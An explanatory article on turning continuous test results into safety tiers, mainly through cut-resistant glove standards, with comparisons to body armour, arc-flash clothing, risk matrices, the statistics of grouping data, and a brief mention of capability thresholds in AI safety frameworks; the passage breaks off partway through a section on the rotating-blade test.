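# Sorting continuous performance measures into safety tiers, from protective equipment to AI

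## From a test result to a tier

A safety tier is one of several ordered groups into which a standard sorts products by their test results. The test usually yields a number on a continuous scale, such as the force needed to cut through a glove or the number of rubs needed to wear a hole in it. The product's label shows only the group. A buyer of work gloves sees "A4" or "D" on the packaging and seldom learns that a load of 1,677 grams cut through the material. Hurricane categories similarly group storms by wind speed. More recently, AI developers and legislators have begun to sort AI systems into tiers.

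Cut-resistant gloves are a convenient example. They are made from tough fibres, often with glass or steel in the yarn, for people who handle sheet metal, broken glass or blades. Laboratories test them on one fairly simple machine, and an American and a European standard sort the same kind of result on different scales.

### The straight-blade cut test

The test estimates the load at which a sharp blade cuts through the material in exactly 20 mm of travel. The international version is ISO's *Protective clothing* (2024), usually cited as ISO 13997, and the closely related American version is ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Measuring Cut Resistance of Materials* (2023), or F2992. The test machine is called a tomodynamometer, which the glove trade shortens to TDM.

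Under the ASTM method, a technician cuts a specimen from the protective part of the glove, usually the palm, and tapes it over a thin strip of copper or aluminium on a curved metal holder. The technician then clamps a new razor blade in place. Weights press the blade and specimen together, and a motor draws the blade across once at about 2.5 mm per second. When the blade cuts through, it touches the metal strip and closes an electrical circuit, and the technician records how far the blade travelled. If it travels 50 mm without cutting through, the load was too light and the technician records "no cut". The technician discards the blade after each pass because glass and steel fibres blunt it. This blunting is a problem in an older rotating-blade test, which passes one blade over the specimen many times.

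New blades also differ from batch to batch, so the technician tests at least one blade in every twenty on a standard sheet of neoprene rubber under a load of 500 grams. The batch is acceptable if the average distance to cut-through is between 15 and 25 mm and no two blades differ by more than 10 mm. The technician then multiplies all later distances by 20 divided by that average. A batch that averages 16 mm on the neoprene is sharper than the nominal blade, so its distances on the glove are multiplied by 1.25.

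One cut says little, since the distance depends on the load. ASTM asks for at least 15 cuts at three or more loads, chosen so that the distances spread between 5 and 50 mm. In its worked example the technician makes five cuts each at 200, 400 and 600 grams, and the average distances come out at about 45, 21 and 12 mm. (These are grams of force, the weight of that mass; 1,000 grams is about 9.8 newtons.) Each additional 200 grams cuts the distance roughly in half, which means that the logarithm of the distance falls along a nearly straight line as the load rises. The fitted line is

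log₁₀(distance in mm) = 1.922 − 0.00143 × (load in grams)

Setting the left side to 20 mm and solving for the load gives 435 grams, which ASTM calls the calculated cutting load. This figure is an estimate read off a line, and none of the fifteen cuts in the example used that load. The laboratory has to report a standard deviation with it, here about 45 grams. The European procedure also checks the estimate. According to *EN 388*, a guide from the testing laboratory SATRA, the technician applies the estimated force five more times and accepts it only if the cutting distances stay within a set tolerance.

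The result applies to a smooth, sharp edge sliding across the surface. ASTM excludes serrated edges, saw blades, motorised tools, puncture and tearing from the method. A worker wants to know what happens when a hand slips along a burr on a steel sheet. The cutting load is a proxy for that, which people use because it is easier to measure.

### Cut points and the two glove scales

The cutting load is an example of a measure, the continuous quantity that a test produces. A cut point is the value of the measure at which one tier ends and the next begins. The laboratory assigns the tier that begins at the highest cut point the result reaches. Replacing a measure with a tier in this way is called discretisation.

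The American scale comes from ANSI/ISEA 105, a voluntary standard that the International Safety Equipment Association develops. It has had nine cut levels since a 2016 revision. The European scale has six levels and comes from CEN's *Protective gloves against mechanical risks* (2018), known as EN 388. It is used well beyond Europe because many countries outside the EU asked for an international version, which ISO published as *Protective gloves against mechanical risks* (2018). The table compares the cut points that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists for the 2024 edition of ANSI/ISEA 105 with those that SATRA gives for EN 388. Each scale is defined in one unit, and the figures in the other unit are conversions.

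| ANSI/ISEA 105 level | Lowest result (grams) | In newtons | EN 388 level | Lowest result (newtons) | In grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 200 | 2.0 | A | 2 | 204 |
| A2 | 500 | 4.9 | B | 5 | 510 |
| A3 | 1,000 | 9.8 | C | 10 | 1,020 |
| A4 | 1,500 | 14.7 | D | 15 | 1,530 |
| A5 | 2,200 | 21.6 | E | 22 | 2,243 |
| A6 | 3,000 | 29.4 | F | 30 | 3,059 |
| A7 | 4,000 | 39.2 | – | – | – |
| A8 | 5,000 | 49.0 | – | – | – |
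| A9 | 6,000 | 58.8 | – | – | – |

ASTM had seven laboratories test a blend of glass fibre, high-strength polyethylene and polyester, and their results averaged 1,677 grams. This is between 1,500 and 2,200, so a glove made of it is an A4. The same load in newtons is 16.4, which is between 15 and 22, so the glove is also a D. The conversion assumes that the two versions of the test would give the same load, which is reasonable but not guaranteed. The glove maker uvex (2025) cautions in its catalogue that fabrics are comparable only if the laboratories used the same method and the same type of machine.

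The first six cut points are nearly the same in the American and European systems, though one gives them in grams and the other in newtons. They differ by about two per cent, enough that a material scoring 1,510 grams (14.8 newtons) would be an A4 in America but only a C in Europe. The labels are also easy to confuse, since every American level begins with an A and the weakest European grade is A.

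The scales diverge at higher levels. Two of the steel-reinforced materials in ASTM's trial averaged 3,123 and 9,384 grams, which makes them an A6 and an A9 on the American scale but both an F on the European scale, where F covers everything from 30 newtons up. SATRA reports that a planned revision of the international version would add a level G from 40 newtons, although the new edition of ISO's *Protective gloves against mechanical risks* was still a committee draft in June 2026. G would be open-ended, as A9 is now. Gloves that fail to reach 200 grams on the American scale or 2 newtons on the European scale get no cut level, so both scales also have an unlabelled bottom tier.

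A single glove usually has several tiers. Under EN 388, a mark such as 4X43DP lists separate results. The first 4 means that the palm withstood at least 8,000 rubs with abrasive paper, and the X means that nobody ran the rotating-blade test. The second 4 means that tearing the material took at least 75 newtons, and the 3 means that puncturing it with a blunt spike took at least 100. D is the straight-blade level, and P means that the glove passed an impact test. The way the deciding number is chosen also differs between properties. The abrasion level of a single-layer material is based on the worst of four specimens, whereas the straight-blade level is based on the estimate from the fitted line, which is closer to an average.

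### What arithmetic a tier allows

Tiers form an ordinal scale, which gives order but not distance. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who named the common types of scale in 1946, contrasted it with the ratio scale, which has equal units and a true zero. Grams of cutting load are on a ratio scale, so 3,000 grams is twice 1,500. Tier labels keep only the order, so an A4 glove resisted more load in the test than an A2 glove, but not necessarily twice as much.

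Stevens's criterion is whether a statement stays true when the levels are relabelled in the same order. Suppose ISEA renamed its nine levels 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 40, 41, 42 and 100. The new names would not change which of two gloves ranks higher, how many gloves in a storeroom are at A4 or above, or which tier the median glove falls in, because these depend only on order. Differences, ratios and averages of the labels would change, so the original labels don't support them.

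Tier numbers can't be reliably averaged, because each tier covers a range of results. One A2 glove and one A6 glove don't necessarily average to A4. The A2 glove could be anywhere from 500 to 999 grams and the A6 anywhere from 3,000 to 3,999, so their mean lies between 1,750 and 2,499 grams, which may be an A4 or an A5. The steps between tiers also differ in size. Going from the bottom of A1 to the bottom of A2 takes 300 more grams, while going from A4 to A5 takes 700 and from A6 to A7 takes 1,000. A buyer also can't add the digits in 4X43DP to get a total, because a 4 for abrasion and a 4 for tearing have no common unit.

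Unlike tier numbers, loads in grams can be compared as ratios, but those ratios describe only load. A glove that withstands twice the load may not prevent twice as many injuries. That also depends on the risk curve, the relation between the measure and the probability of harm, which a cutting machine can't measure.

### Pass or fail

A pass/fail test, such as the one for the P in the glove mark, is the same procedure with one cut point and two tiers. The technician lays the padded part of the glove over a domed anvil, drops a 2.5 kg striker on it with an energy of 5 joules, and records the peak force that comes through. The glove passes if the mean force is no more than 7.0 kilonewtons, no single blow transmits more than 9.0, and the glove does not shatter into sharp pieces. A glove that lets through a mean of 6.9 kilonewtons and one that lets through 3 both receive a P.

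The committee that writes a standard chooses the number of tiers and can later change it. According to SATRA, the draft revision that would add level G would also replace the simple pass for impact with two levels, although the striker and anvil would still produce the same kind of number.

### Tiers that name different threats

The US National Institute of Justice sets levels for police body armour that look like the glove scale, but it defines each level by the ammunition the armour has to stop. Its two handgun levels, HG1 and HG2, and three rifle levels, RF1 to RF3, each specify particular bullets at particular speeds. Armour passes a level if the bullets don't go through and the dent in the clay behind the armour isn't too deep; otherwise it fails. Moving up a level changes the bullet's calibre, construction and speed all at once. Because the scale doesn't measure a single quantity, there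 is no cut point between RF1 and RF2 like the one at 1,500 grams between A3 and A4.

Glove levels fall in order automatically, because a material that reaches 2,200 grams has also passed 1,500. For armour, the order has to be built into the tests, because some polyethylene plates stop a 7.62 mm rifle bullet with a plain lead core but let through a lighter 5.56 mm bullet with a steel tip. The institute therefore requires RF2 plates to stop every RF1 bullet as well as the steel-tipped one, so any plate that meets RF2 also meets RF1.

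Gloves have a small version of the same problem. A blunt spike and a hypodermic needle both puncture, but a fabric that resists one may do little against the other. uvex notes that until the 2016 revision, the American standard had only one puncture test and did not specify which hazard it covered. It now has two tests, each with its own measure and its own five levels. Each scale divides a continuous force into levels, but the levels on one scale cannot be ranked against those on the other.

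### What people use tiers for

The levels are most often used to choose equipment. ANSI pairs each level with typical jobs, such as A1 for handling cardboard, A4 for construction and for handling glass or metal, and A7 for metal stamping and sorting recycling. A safety manager can match a task to a level without understanding regression, and can compare brands that describe their yarns differently. The pairings are rough, and some jobs appear at several levels (packaging is listed under both A1 and A4).

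Purchasing rules need a firm cutoff. A company that writes "A5 or higher" into a tender can reject a bid based on the label, without running its own test, and suppliers know in advance what will qualify. This rule uses only the order of the tiers, so it is a legitimate use of an ordinal scale.

Tiers can also trigger legal duties. SATRA interprets the EU's regulation on protective equipment to mean that, since April 2019, gloves for mechanical protection cannot legally be placed on the European market without certification to the current EN 388. A maker may print the standard's pictogram only on a glove that reaches at least the lowest level in one or more properties. If a glove reaches level 1 or better for tear resistance, the maker must also warn users against wearing it near moving machinery that could catch it. The likely reason is that a strong glove caught in a machine would hold on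 to the hand instead of ripping free. The same tear-resistance level can therefore indicate protection in one setting and a hazard in another.

Artificial intelligence has counterparts to each of these pieces. An evaluation score, such as the share of a set of hacking tasks that a model completes, is a measure in the sense used for gloves. So is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some laws attach duties to models above a given amount of compute. Developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. These frameworks use capability thresholds as cut points. Each threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. Developers often state these thresholds in words, by describing what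 a model could do or help someone do, which makes them more like the armour levels than the glove levels.

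## What grouping discards, and when the loss changes a decision

An A4 label means that a glove's cutting load is between 1,500 and 2,200 grams. A safety manager who needs a single figure, perhaps to compare the glove with an older one whose load she knows, would sensibly guess the midpoint of 1,850 grams. Her likely error depends on the width of the tier.

### The error within one tier

Suppose the gloves in a tier of width w lie evenly across it. The error e in the midpoint guess is then equally likely to take any value from −w/2 to +w/2. Its average is zero, because overestimates and underestimates cancel, so statisticians average the squares of the errors instead:

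mean squared error = (1/w) ∫ e² de, taken from −w/2 to w/2, = w²/12

Taking the square root converts this back into grams and gives a typical error of w/√12, or about 0.29w. For A4, which is 700 grams wide, the typical error is 202 grams. For a tier 2,000 grams wide, like level 4 of the American scale before 2016, it is 577 grams. The largest possible errors are half the width, or 350 and 1,000 grams.

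The current American scale is coarsest at the bottom in proportion to the load. A1 is only 300 grams wide, but its typical error of 87 grams is a quarter of its midpoint. The typical error for A7 is 289 grams, about 6 per cent of its midpoint. An exact figure would also contain some error. In ASTM's worked example, a material rated A1 at 435 grams had a standard deviation of about 45 grams from the test itself, roughly half of what the grouping adds.

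The formula fails for an open-ended tier such as A9, which has no midpoint. A reader can't tell from the A9 label that a material reached 9,384 grams.

Many buyers read the label as a guarantee instead of guessing the midpoint, and assume that an A4 glove withstands 1,500 grams and no more. If gloves are spread evenly across the tier, these buyers underestimate by half its width (w/2) on average, here 350 grams, but they never overestimate, apart from errors in the test. Someone who only wants to know whether a glove reaches 1,500 grams loses nothing by reading the label this way.

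### How many tiers are enough

Variance, the mean squared distance of results from their overall average, measures how much products differ. Replacing each result with its tier's average keeps the differences between tiers and discards those within them. If products are spread evenly over the whole scale and it is divided into n equal tiers, each tier is 1/n as wide as the scale, so the variance within tiers is 1/n² of the total. Two tiers therefore keep 75 per cent of the variance, and four keep 94 per cent.

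Products may instead cluster around a typical value, as in the bell-shaped normal distribution. The standard figures for that case come from electrical engineering. A device that digitizes a continuous signal sorts the signal's strength into a fixed number of ranges and sends one value for each range. Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, worked out which ranges and values minimize the mean squared error. Each value must be the average of the signals in its range, and each cut point must lie halfway between the values on either side of it.

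With two ranges, the best cut is at the mean, which for a normal distribution is also the median. The upper half averages √(2/π), or 0.798, standard deviations above the mean, and the lower half averages the same distance below it. The variance of these two averages is 0.798², or 2/π, so a median split keeps 64 per cent of the variance and discards 36 per cent. There is no simple formula for three or more ranges. Max guessed the first value, calculated the others in turn from his two conditions, checked whether the last one was the average of its range, and repeated the process on an IBM 709 until it was. The table compares his results with those for an even spread.

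| Number of tiers | Variance kept, even spread | Variance kept, normal distribution with best cut points | Typical error left, normal distribution (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 64% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 89% | 81% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 94% | 88% | 0.34 |
| 5 | 96% | 92% | 0.28 |
| 8 | 98% | 97% | 0.19 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few tiers. Going from two tiers to three recovers 17 percentage points of the variance, while going from five to eight recovers about 5. The number of cut points matters more than their exact position. Max also calculated the best scale with equally spaced values, which most commercial equipment of the time required. With five ranges, it kept 91.8 per cent of the variance, compared with 92.0 per cent for the best possible scale. Five tiers with a fifth of the products in each would keep about 90 per cent.

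Cox (1957) had already studied the same problem in statistics, asking how to condense normally distributed observations into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible. Eubank (1982) showed in *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation* that the average loss in Cox's formulation is proportional to the variance within groups, which is the quantity Max minimised. Survey designers can use the same mathematics to divide a population into strata before sampling. Hung and Kshirsagar (1984), in *A note on optimum grouping and the relative discriminating power*, connected Cox's measure to earlier work on how well populations can be told apart using grouped data.

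By this standard, the nine American glove levels are fine-grained enough for most purposes, leaving aside the top level, which has no upper limit. But mean squared error gives a 200-gram error the same weight anywhere on the scale, and it doesn't account for what the user intends to do with the result.

### The statistical case against grouping

Medical and psychological researchers often split a continuous measurement into "high" and "low" before they look for a link with some outcome, and methodologists have advised against this for decades. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated how much the split weakens a correlation. If two normally distributed quantities have a correlation of r, splitting one of them at its mean reduces the correlation to 0.798r. The share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for is the square of the correlation, so it falls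 to 0.637 of what it was, which is the same factor of 2/π as in the two-tier case.

The split reduces statistical power, the chance that a study detects a link that really exists. With a correlation of 0.30 and 80 subjects, a researcher using the original measurements has a 78 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. After the split, the chance falls to 57 per cent, the same as if the researcher had kept the original measurements but studied only 50 subjects.

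A cut discards more of the explained variation the further it is from the mean. A cut one standard deviation away keeps 44 per cent, and a cut at 1.5 standard deviations keeps 27 per cent. This matters for safety tiers because a committee that wants to single out the most hazardous or most protective products will tend to put its line well away from the middle.

Cohen assumed normal distributions and a straight-line relation. He accepted that real data might lose somewhat less, and that a split can raise the correlation when the outcome changes in a sudden step. If injury risk dropped sharply at one cutting load, a tier boundary at that load would describe the risk better than a straight line. Cohen thought such cases were uncommon in the behavioural sciences, and that a flexible curve fitted to the original data would handle them better than a split.

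Splitting a measure into two groups loses the most information. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, likened a median split to discarding a third of the data, but added that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups. Max's figures are consistent with this. Altman and Royston's other objection applies to any number of groups. People just either side of a cut point receive different labels although they are nearly alike, while people at opposite ends of a group receive the same one.

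Grouping can also change a study's conclusion. Between 1971 and 1977, doctors randomly assigned 248 patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a chronic liver disease, to the drug azathioprine or a placebo. By chance, the two sets of patients differed slightly in their levels of bilirubin, a blood pigment that strongly predicts survival in this disease, so a fair comparison has to adjust for the difference. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, made the adjustment in several ways for the 207 patients with usable records.

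| How bilirubin entered the analysis | Estimated reduction in death rate from the drug | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for bilirubin | 17% | 0.35 |
| Two groups, split at the median | 24% | 0.17 |
| Four groups | 33% | 0.046 |
| Eight groups | 42% | 0.009 |
| Continuous (logarithm) | 39% | 0.014 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. Every row uses the same patients and deaths. The drug appears to work when the analysis uses the full bilirubin measurements, but appears unproven when they are split at the median. Using four groups brings the p-value below 0.05 but still understates the effect, and using eight comes close to the continuous result. Royston and colleagues describe the trial as a rather extreme example, because adjusting for a small imbalance changed the estimated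 effect so much.

They were most critical of cut points that researchers pick from the data. An analyst tries every possible cut point, keeps the one with the smallest p-value, and reports it as if no search had taken place. With so many attempts, one will often look significant by luck, so the rate of false positives rises from the intended 5 per cent to between 25 and 50 per cent. The method also exaggerates the difference between the two groups, and the cut points it produces are unstable. Royston and colleagues randomly split the liver patients into halves 50 times and looked for the best age cut in each half. In 41 of the 50 splits, one half gave a cut near 52 years and the other near 65, so a patient of 60 would have counted as old in one half and young in the other.

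Sports scientists have had a similar argument about training loads. Coaches often track the ratio of an athlete's load over the past week to the average over the past four, and researchers have sorted these ratios into bands to see which have more injuries. In *Modelling training loads and injuries*, Carey, Crossley and colleagues tested this practice by taking real ratios from Australian football and soccer and assigning artificial injuries at random according to a risk curve they had chosen, so that they knew the right answer. They generated 100 datasets for each curve and sample size, and analysed each dataset with three kinds of grouping and two methods that fit a smooth curve.

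In one set of simulations, every athlete had the same 5 per cent risk whatever the ratio, so any link between ratio and risk was a false discovery. With 5,000 observations, the three grouped methods found a link in 21, 16 and 16 of the 100 datasets, and the continuous methods in 7 and 3. At least one grouped method found a link in 42 datasets. A researcher who chooses among groupings after seeing the results therefore has a good chance of finding a link even when none exists.

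Much of this gap comes from how the grouped models were tested rather than from grouping itself. Carey and colleagues followed common practice in the field by comparing each group with a reference group and counting a discovery if any comparison was significant, but they gave each continuous model one overall test. A single overall test of the groups would have brought the false discoveries much closer to 5 per cent. Changing only the reference group reduced one method's false discoveries from 21 to 11.

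When the simulated risk was U-shaped, with the lowest risk in the middle, two of the grouped methods missed the link in 59 and 57 of 100 datasets of 1,000 observations, compared with 12 and 19 for the continuous methods. The third grouped method, which used seven bands, missed it in 5, but it also had the most false discoveries. The grouped curves still matched the true risk less closely than the continuous ones, because they stayed flat within each band and then jumped. Grouping into fifths did particularly badly because the top band combined moderately high ratios with extreme ones, which greatly understated the risk of the extreme ones.

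### When one cut point loses nothing

All of this concerns people who want to estimate a quantity or trace a curve. A purchasing manager only has to accept or reject a glove, so he doesn't need to distinguish between two gloves he would accept.

Suppose he can buy the glove on offer or pay more for a tougher one that would prevent any injury. He can go wrong in two ways. If he pays for the tougher glove and no accident would have happened, he wastes an amount K. If he buys the ordinary glove and a worker is injured, the cost is L. Let p be the probability of injury with the ordinary glove. Buying that glove has an expected cost of pL, and buying the tougher one has an expected cost of (1 − p)K. The tougher glove is the better choice when

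pL > (1 − p)K, which is the same as p > K/(K + L)

The right-hand side depends only on the two costs. The manager finds the cutting load at which the risk curve crosses this probability and makes it his cut point. If risk falls steadily as the load rises, he should accept every glove above that point and reject every glove below it. A label that shows only whether a glove is above or below the cut point leads him to the same choice as the exact load would, even though two tiers discard at least a quarter of the variance in the cases above.

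An invented example shows how much depends on whether the tier's cut point matches the manager's own. Suppose the yearly probability of an injury is 16 per cent with a 500-gram glove and halves with every further 500 grams. A needless upgrade costs $40 a worker and an injury costs $960, so the critical probability is 40/1,000, or 4 per cent. The risk falls to that level at 1,500 grams, which is exactly where A4 begins. The manager can therefore write "A4 or higher" into his tender and make the same decision as he would with the exact gram scores.

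Other buyers will have different cut points:

- If an injury costs $1,960, because the workers are highly skilled and hard to replace, the critical probability is 2 per cent and the cut point rises to 2,000 grams.
- If workers handle twice as much sheet metal and run twice the risk at every load, with the original costs, the cut point also rises to 2,000 grams.
- If the tougher glove is so stiff that a needless upgrade costs $83 in slower work, again with the original injury cost, the critical probability is about 8 per cent and the cut point falls to 1,000 grams.

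A cut point of 2,000 grams lies inside A4, so the label no longer separates the gloves this buyer should accept from those she should reject. The expected cost of a wrong choice is the difference between pL and (1 − p)K, or |p(K + L) − K|. It is zero at her cut point and grows with distance from it. With the $1,960 injury, accepting a 1,500-gram glove costs her $40 a worker more than upgrading would, and rejecting a glove just short of 2,200 grams costs her a little under $10. If she has only the labels, she will usually do better to demand A5, unless most A4 gloves on the market are near the top of the tier.

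A buyer choosing between two actions needs one cut point, a buyer choosing among three needs two, and neither benefits from more tiers. Buyers' cut points differ, which is one reason for a published scale to have more tiers than any one buyer needs. The alternative is to publish the measured value and let each buyer apply their own cut point.

In notes on categorising variables for Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the biostatistician Frank Harrell argues that the cut should be made on the predicted risk, according to what the user stands to lose, and not on any one of the measurements used to predict it. A fixed cut on one measurement cannot be right for everyone because the best place for it depends on all the others. In his example, a patient with a blood pressure of 162 tells the doctor "162", not "above 160", and her risk of a stroke is much lower than that of someone at 200. What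 the doctor should do at a given reading would also depend on age and other conditions. For gloves, the other measurements might include the sharpness of the metal, the hours of handling and whether the worker also wears protective sleeves.

Royston and colleagues reach a similar position from the statistical side. They accept that doctors have to sort patients to treat them, but they object to grouping the individual measurements before calculating a patient's risk. With the liver data, they first calculated a continuous risk score from all the relevant measurements, then divided it into four groups, in which the chance of surviving three years ranged from about 25 to 90 per cent.

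### Choosing clothing for an arc flash

A standard for electrical work lets employers use either the number or the tier. An arc flash is a burst of heat and light from a current that jumps through the air, for example when a tool slips inside a live switchboard. Engineers express the heat that would reach a worker as incident energy, in calories per square centimetre (cal/cm²). Bare skin begins to suffer second-degree burns at about 1.2 cal/cm². Protective clothing has an arc rating in the same unit, so users can compare it directly with the hazard.

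The National Fire Protection Association's NFPA 70E is the American standard for electrical safety at work. Its 2024 edition gives employers two ways to choose protective clothing. An engineer can calculate the incident energy and choose clothing with an arc rating at least as high. Or the employer can look up the equipment in a table, which assigns one of four categories based on the type of equipment, its voltage, the current available in a fault and the time the protective device takes to cut the power. Clothing for the four categories must have arc ratings of at least 4, 8, 25 and 40 cal/cm².

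If the calculated energy for a task is 9 cal/cm², the worker needs clothing rated at 9 or above. Makers commonly sell garments rated at about 12, which exceeds the calculated energy by about a third. The worker can wear a coverall or a shirt and trousers with that rating, along with an arc-rated face shield and balaclava.

Suppose the employer instead uses the category scale for the same 9 calories. Category 2 clothing need only be rated for 8, so the worker needs category 3, which starts at 25, nearly three times the calculated energy. Reaching that rating usually takes a multilayer suit, and the worker has to wear a full hood instead of the shield. The suit protects better if the calculation was too low, but it is heavier and traps more body heat, and the hood narrows the worker's view and muffles sound. How much this matters depends on the weather and the length of the job, but a worker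 who is overheated and can't see well may be more likely to drop a tool into live equipment.

NFPA 70E forbids this conversion. An employer may use either method for a given piece of equipment but not both, and may not use a calculated energy to pick a category. The category has to come from the table, which doesn't use the calculated 9 calories. The table might lead to category 2, whose minimum is one calorie below that figure, or to much heavier protection than the task needs.

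The useful cut points for choosing arc-flash clothing are the ratings of the garments in the storeroom. A plant that stocks garments rated at 8, 12, 25 and 40 calories has four options, but the category scale has no line at 12. The calculation is therefore most useful for tasks between 8 and 12 calories, where it would lead to the 12-calorie garment instead of the 25-calorie suit. For a task at 20 calories, both methods would lead to the 25-calorie suit, so the exact figure wouldn't change the decision.

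### Combining tiers

Organisations often rate hazards on two tiered scales, one for how likely an accident is and one for how bad it would be. A grid called a risk matrix then assigns a colour or priority to each combination. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that these grids can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

The size of a risk here means its expected loss, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by its cost. For example, a risk matrix might have two tiers for probability and two for cost. A yearly probability of 50 per cent or more counts as high, and so does a cost of $500,000 or more. A hazard is low priority if both ratings are low, medium if only one is high, and top priority if both are high.

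| Hazard | Yearly probability | Cost of an accident | Matrix priority | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift scrapes | 70% | $50,000 | Medium | $35,000 |
| Conveyor breakdown | 37.5% | $375,000 | Low | $140,625 |
| Warehouse fire | 5% | $700,000 | Medium | $35,000 |

The conveyor has four times the expected loss of either of the other hazards but the lowest priority. It falls moderately short of both cut points, while the forklift hazard passes one and falls far below the other. The matrix does not record these distances.

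The example depends to some extent on carefully chosen hazards, because it requires the more frequent accidents to cost less. Many workplaces fit this pattern, since few would tolerate accidents that were both frequent and ruinous. In the table, each hazard's probability and its cost in millions of dollars add up to 0.75. For any set of hazards with that property, every hazard that the matrix rates medium has an expected loss of $125,000 or less, and every hazard that it rates low has a larger one. A manager who followed the matrix's order of priority would therefore do worse than one who picked hazards at random.

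When probability and severity rise together, the matrix does much better, because the worst hazards are high on both scales. More tiers also help by making the cells smaller, but they don't remove the problem. Two hazards can still fall into different tiers on one scale but share a tier on the other, even when they differ greatly on that second scale.

Where the estimates exist, it is safer to multiply them first and sort the results afterwards, much as Royston and colleagues did with their patients. A single cut point at an expected loss of $100,000 would put the conveyor in the upper tier and the other two hazards in the lower one. A firm that could not survive a $700,000 fire still has good reason to rank the fire above the conveyor, and it can do so by giving very large losses extra weight before sorting.

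## Choosing the cut points and checking them against injuries

A committee that writes a standard has to choose cut points for thousands of buyers without knowing their costs, and often without knowing the risk curve. Most of the methods it can use therefore don't require injury data.

### Five ways to place a cut point

The simplest method is to make every tier the same width. The upper part of the American glove scale does this, starting a new level every 1,000 grams from A6 to A9. A tier of that width has a typical midpoint error of 289 grams wherever it lies on the scale. That is 19 per cent of the midpoint for a tier from 1,000 to 2,000 grams, but 5 per cent for one from 5,000 to 6,000.

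A committee can keep the typical error proportional to the score by making each cut point double the last. The error is then about 19 per cent of the midpoint in every tier. EN 388 does almost exactly this for its rotating-blade test, whose five levels start at scores of 1.2, 2.5, 5, 10 and 20. Its abrasion levels grow faster, starting at 100, 500, 2,000 and 8,000 rubs. Growing steps suit a measure with a wide range, because a few tiers can cover both a thin fabric and one that lasts eighty times as long.

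Whether equal or doubling steps describe the danger better depends on the risk curve. In the invented example above, the chance of injury halved with every extra 500 grams. Cut points at 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 grams would then mark risks of 16, 8, 4 and 2 per cent. Doubling cut points at 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 grams would mark risks of 16, 8, 2 and about 0.1 per cent, so the tier from 2,000 to 4,000 grams would include gloves whose risks differ by up to a factor of sixteen. If the risk instead halved each time the load doubled, each doubling cut point would mark half the risk of the one before.

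A committee may also look at the products on sale and set the cut points so that each tier holds a similar share of them. A buyer can then tell from a glove's tier how it ranks against its competitors. But these cut points go out of date as products improve, and a glove can drop a tier at the next revision even though its fabric hasn't changed. The ranking is also a poor measure of safety. If every glove on the market were too weak for sheet metal, a scale with five equal groups would still put a fifth of them in the top tier.

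A committee can also base the cut point on what manufacturers can achieve. It tests current materials and sets a minimum that a reasonable share of them can pass. Feasibility matters most when the law makes a standard compulsory, because regulators would struggle to enforce a minimum that few products meet. This method removes the worst products, but the cut point reflects what the industry could make in the year the committee met.

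The remaining method starts from injuries. Researchers collect the equipment that people wore in accidents, measure it in a laboratory, and estimate how the chance of injury changes with the measurement. The committee decides what chance of injury it will accept and sets the cut point at the corresponding measurement. This is the only one of the five methods that ties a tier to harm. It is also the most expensive, because researchers need equipment and medical records from a fair number of injuries.

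### The 2016 glove revision

The committee behind the American glove scale revised it mostly in response to the products on sale. Until 2016 the scale had five cut levels, the first three of which began where A1 to A3 do now. Level 4 ran from 1,500 to 3,499 grams, and level 5 covered everything from 3,500 grams up. According to the trade magazine The Safety Mag, the committee began work around 2010 and published the new scale in January 2016.

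The people who explained the change to the magazine all worked for suppliers. Matthew Reid, a former head of the committee, worked for DSM Dyneema, which makes a high-strength fibre for cut-resistant gloves. He said the aim was a simpler standard. David Gelpke of the glove maker HexArmor objected that level 4 was too wide, because a safety manager who specified it might get a glove rated at 1,510 grams or one rated at 3,400. Bert Steingard of the distributor Northern Safety said most of the market was in levels 4 and 5. Employers had few materials to choose from when the standard first appeared, but makers had since learned to combine yarns with steel, polyester and glass fibre.

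These are good reasons for narrower tiers, but they also suit a company that sells a 3,400-gram glove. None of the three men cited injury figures for the new cut points.

| Cutting load (grams) | Level before 2016 | Level since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500–2,199 | 4 | A4 |
| 2,200–2,999 | 4 | A5 |
| 3,000–3,499 | 4 | A6 |
| 3,500–3,999 | 5 | A6 |
| 4,000–4,999 | 5 | A7 |
| 5,000–5,999 | 5 | A8 |
| 6,000 and above | 5 | A9 |

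Besides subdividing the old levels, the committee dropped the cut point at 3,500 grams, so gloves scoring 3,400 and 3,600 grams, which used to carry different levels, are now both A6. A company whose tender asked for level 5 has no exact replacement, because level 5 started at 3,500 grams, while A6 starts at 3,000 and A7 at 4,000. A buyer who changed "5" to "A5" would lower the minimum by 1,300 grams.

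The revision also required a single machine, the tomodynamometer, which measures the load needed to cut through in 20 mm of blade travel. Earlier editions also allowed an older machine that used 25 mm. Reid said that the two could give significantly different results for many gloves. The distance alone makes a difference, because a lighter load needs a longer stroke. On the fitted line in ASTM's worked example, the load is 435 grams for 20 mm but about 366 grams for 25 mm. A shift of that proportion would often have left a glove's label unchanged when tiers were 2,000 grams wide, but would have changed it more often with tiers of 700 or 800 grams.

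The new scale's top tier, A9, is still open-ended, so buyers can't tell A9 gloves apart by the label, just as they couldn't with the old level 5. This matters little while few gloves reach A9, but the label becomes less informative as makers improve their yarns. Printing the load next to the tier would let buyers compare these gloves, whereas a new A10 tier would have the same problem at higher loads.

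### Why the rotating-blade test failed

Narrower tiers helped because the cutting load was a reasonable measure to begin with. Europe had a different problem with its older cut test, in which a circular blade moves back and forth over 50 mm of fabric under a constant force of 5 newtons, turning against the direction of travel. The technician counts the cycles until the blade cuts through. To allow for differences between blades, the technician also cuts a standard cotton cloth before and after the glove fabric. If the cotton takes C cycles on average and the glove takes T, the score is

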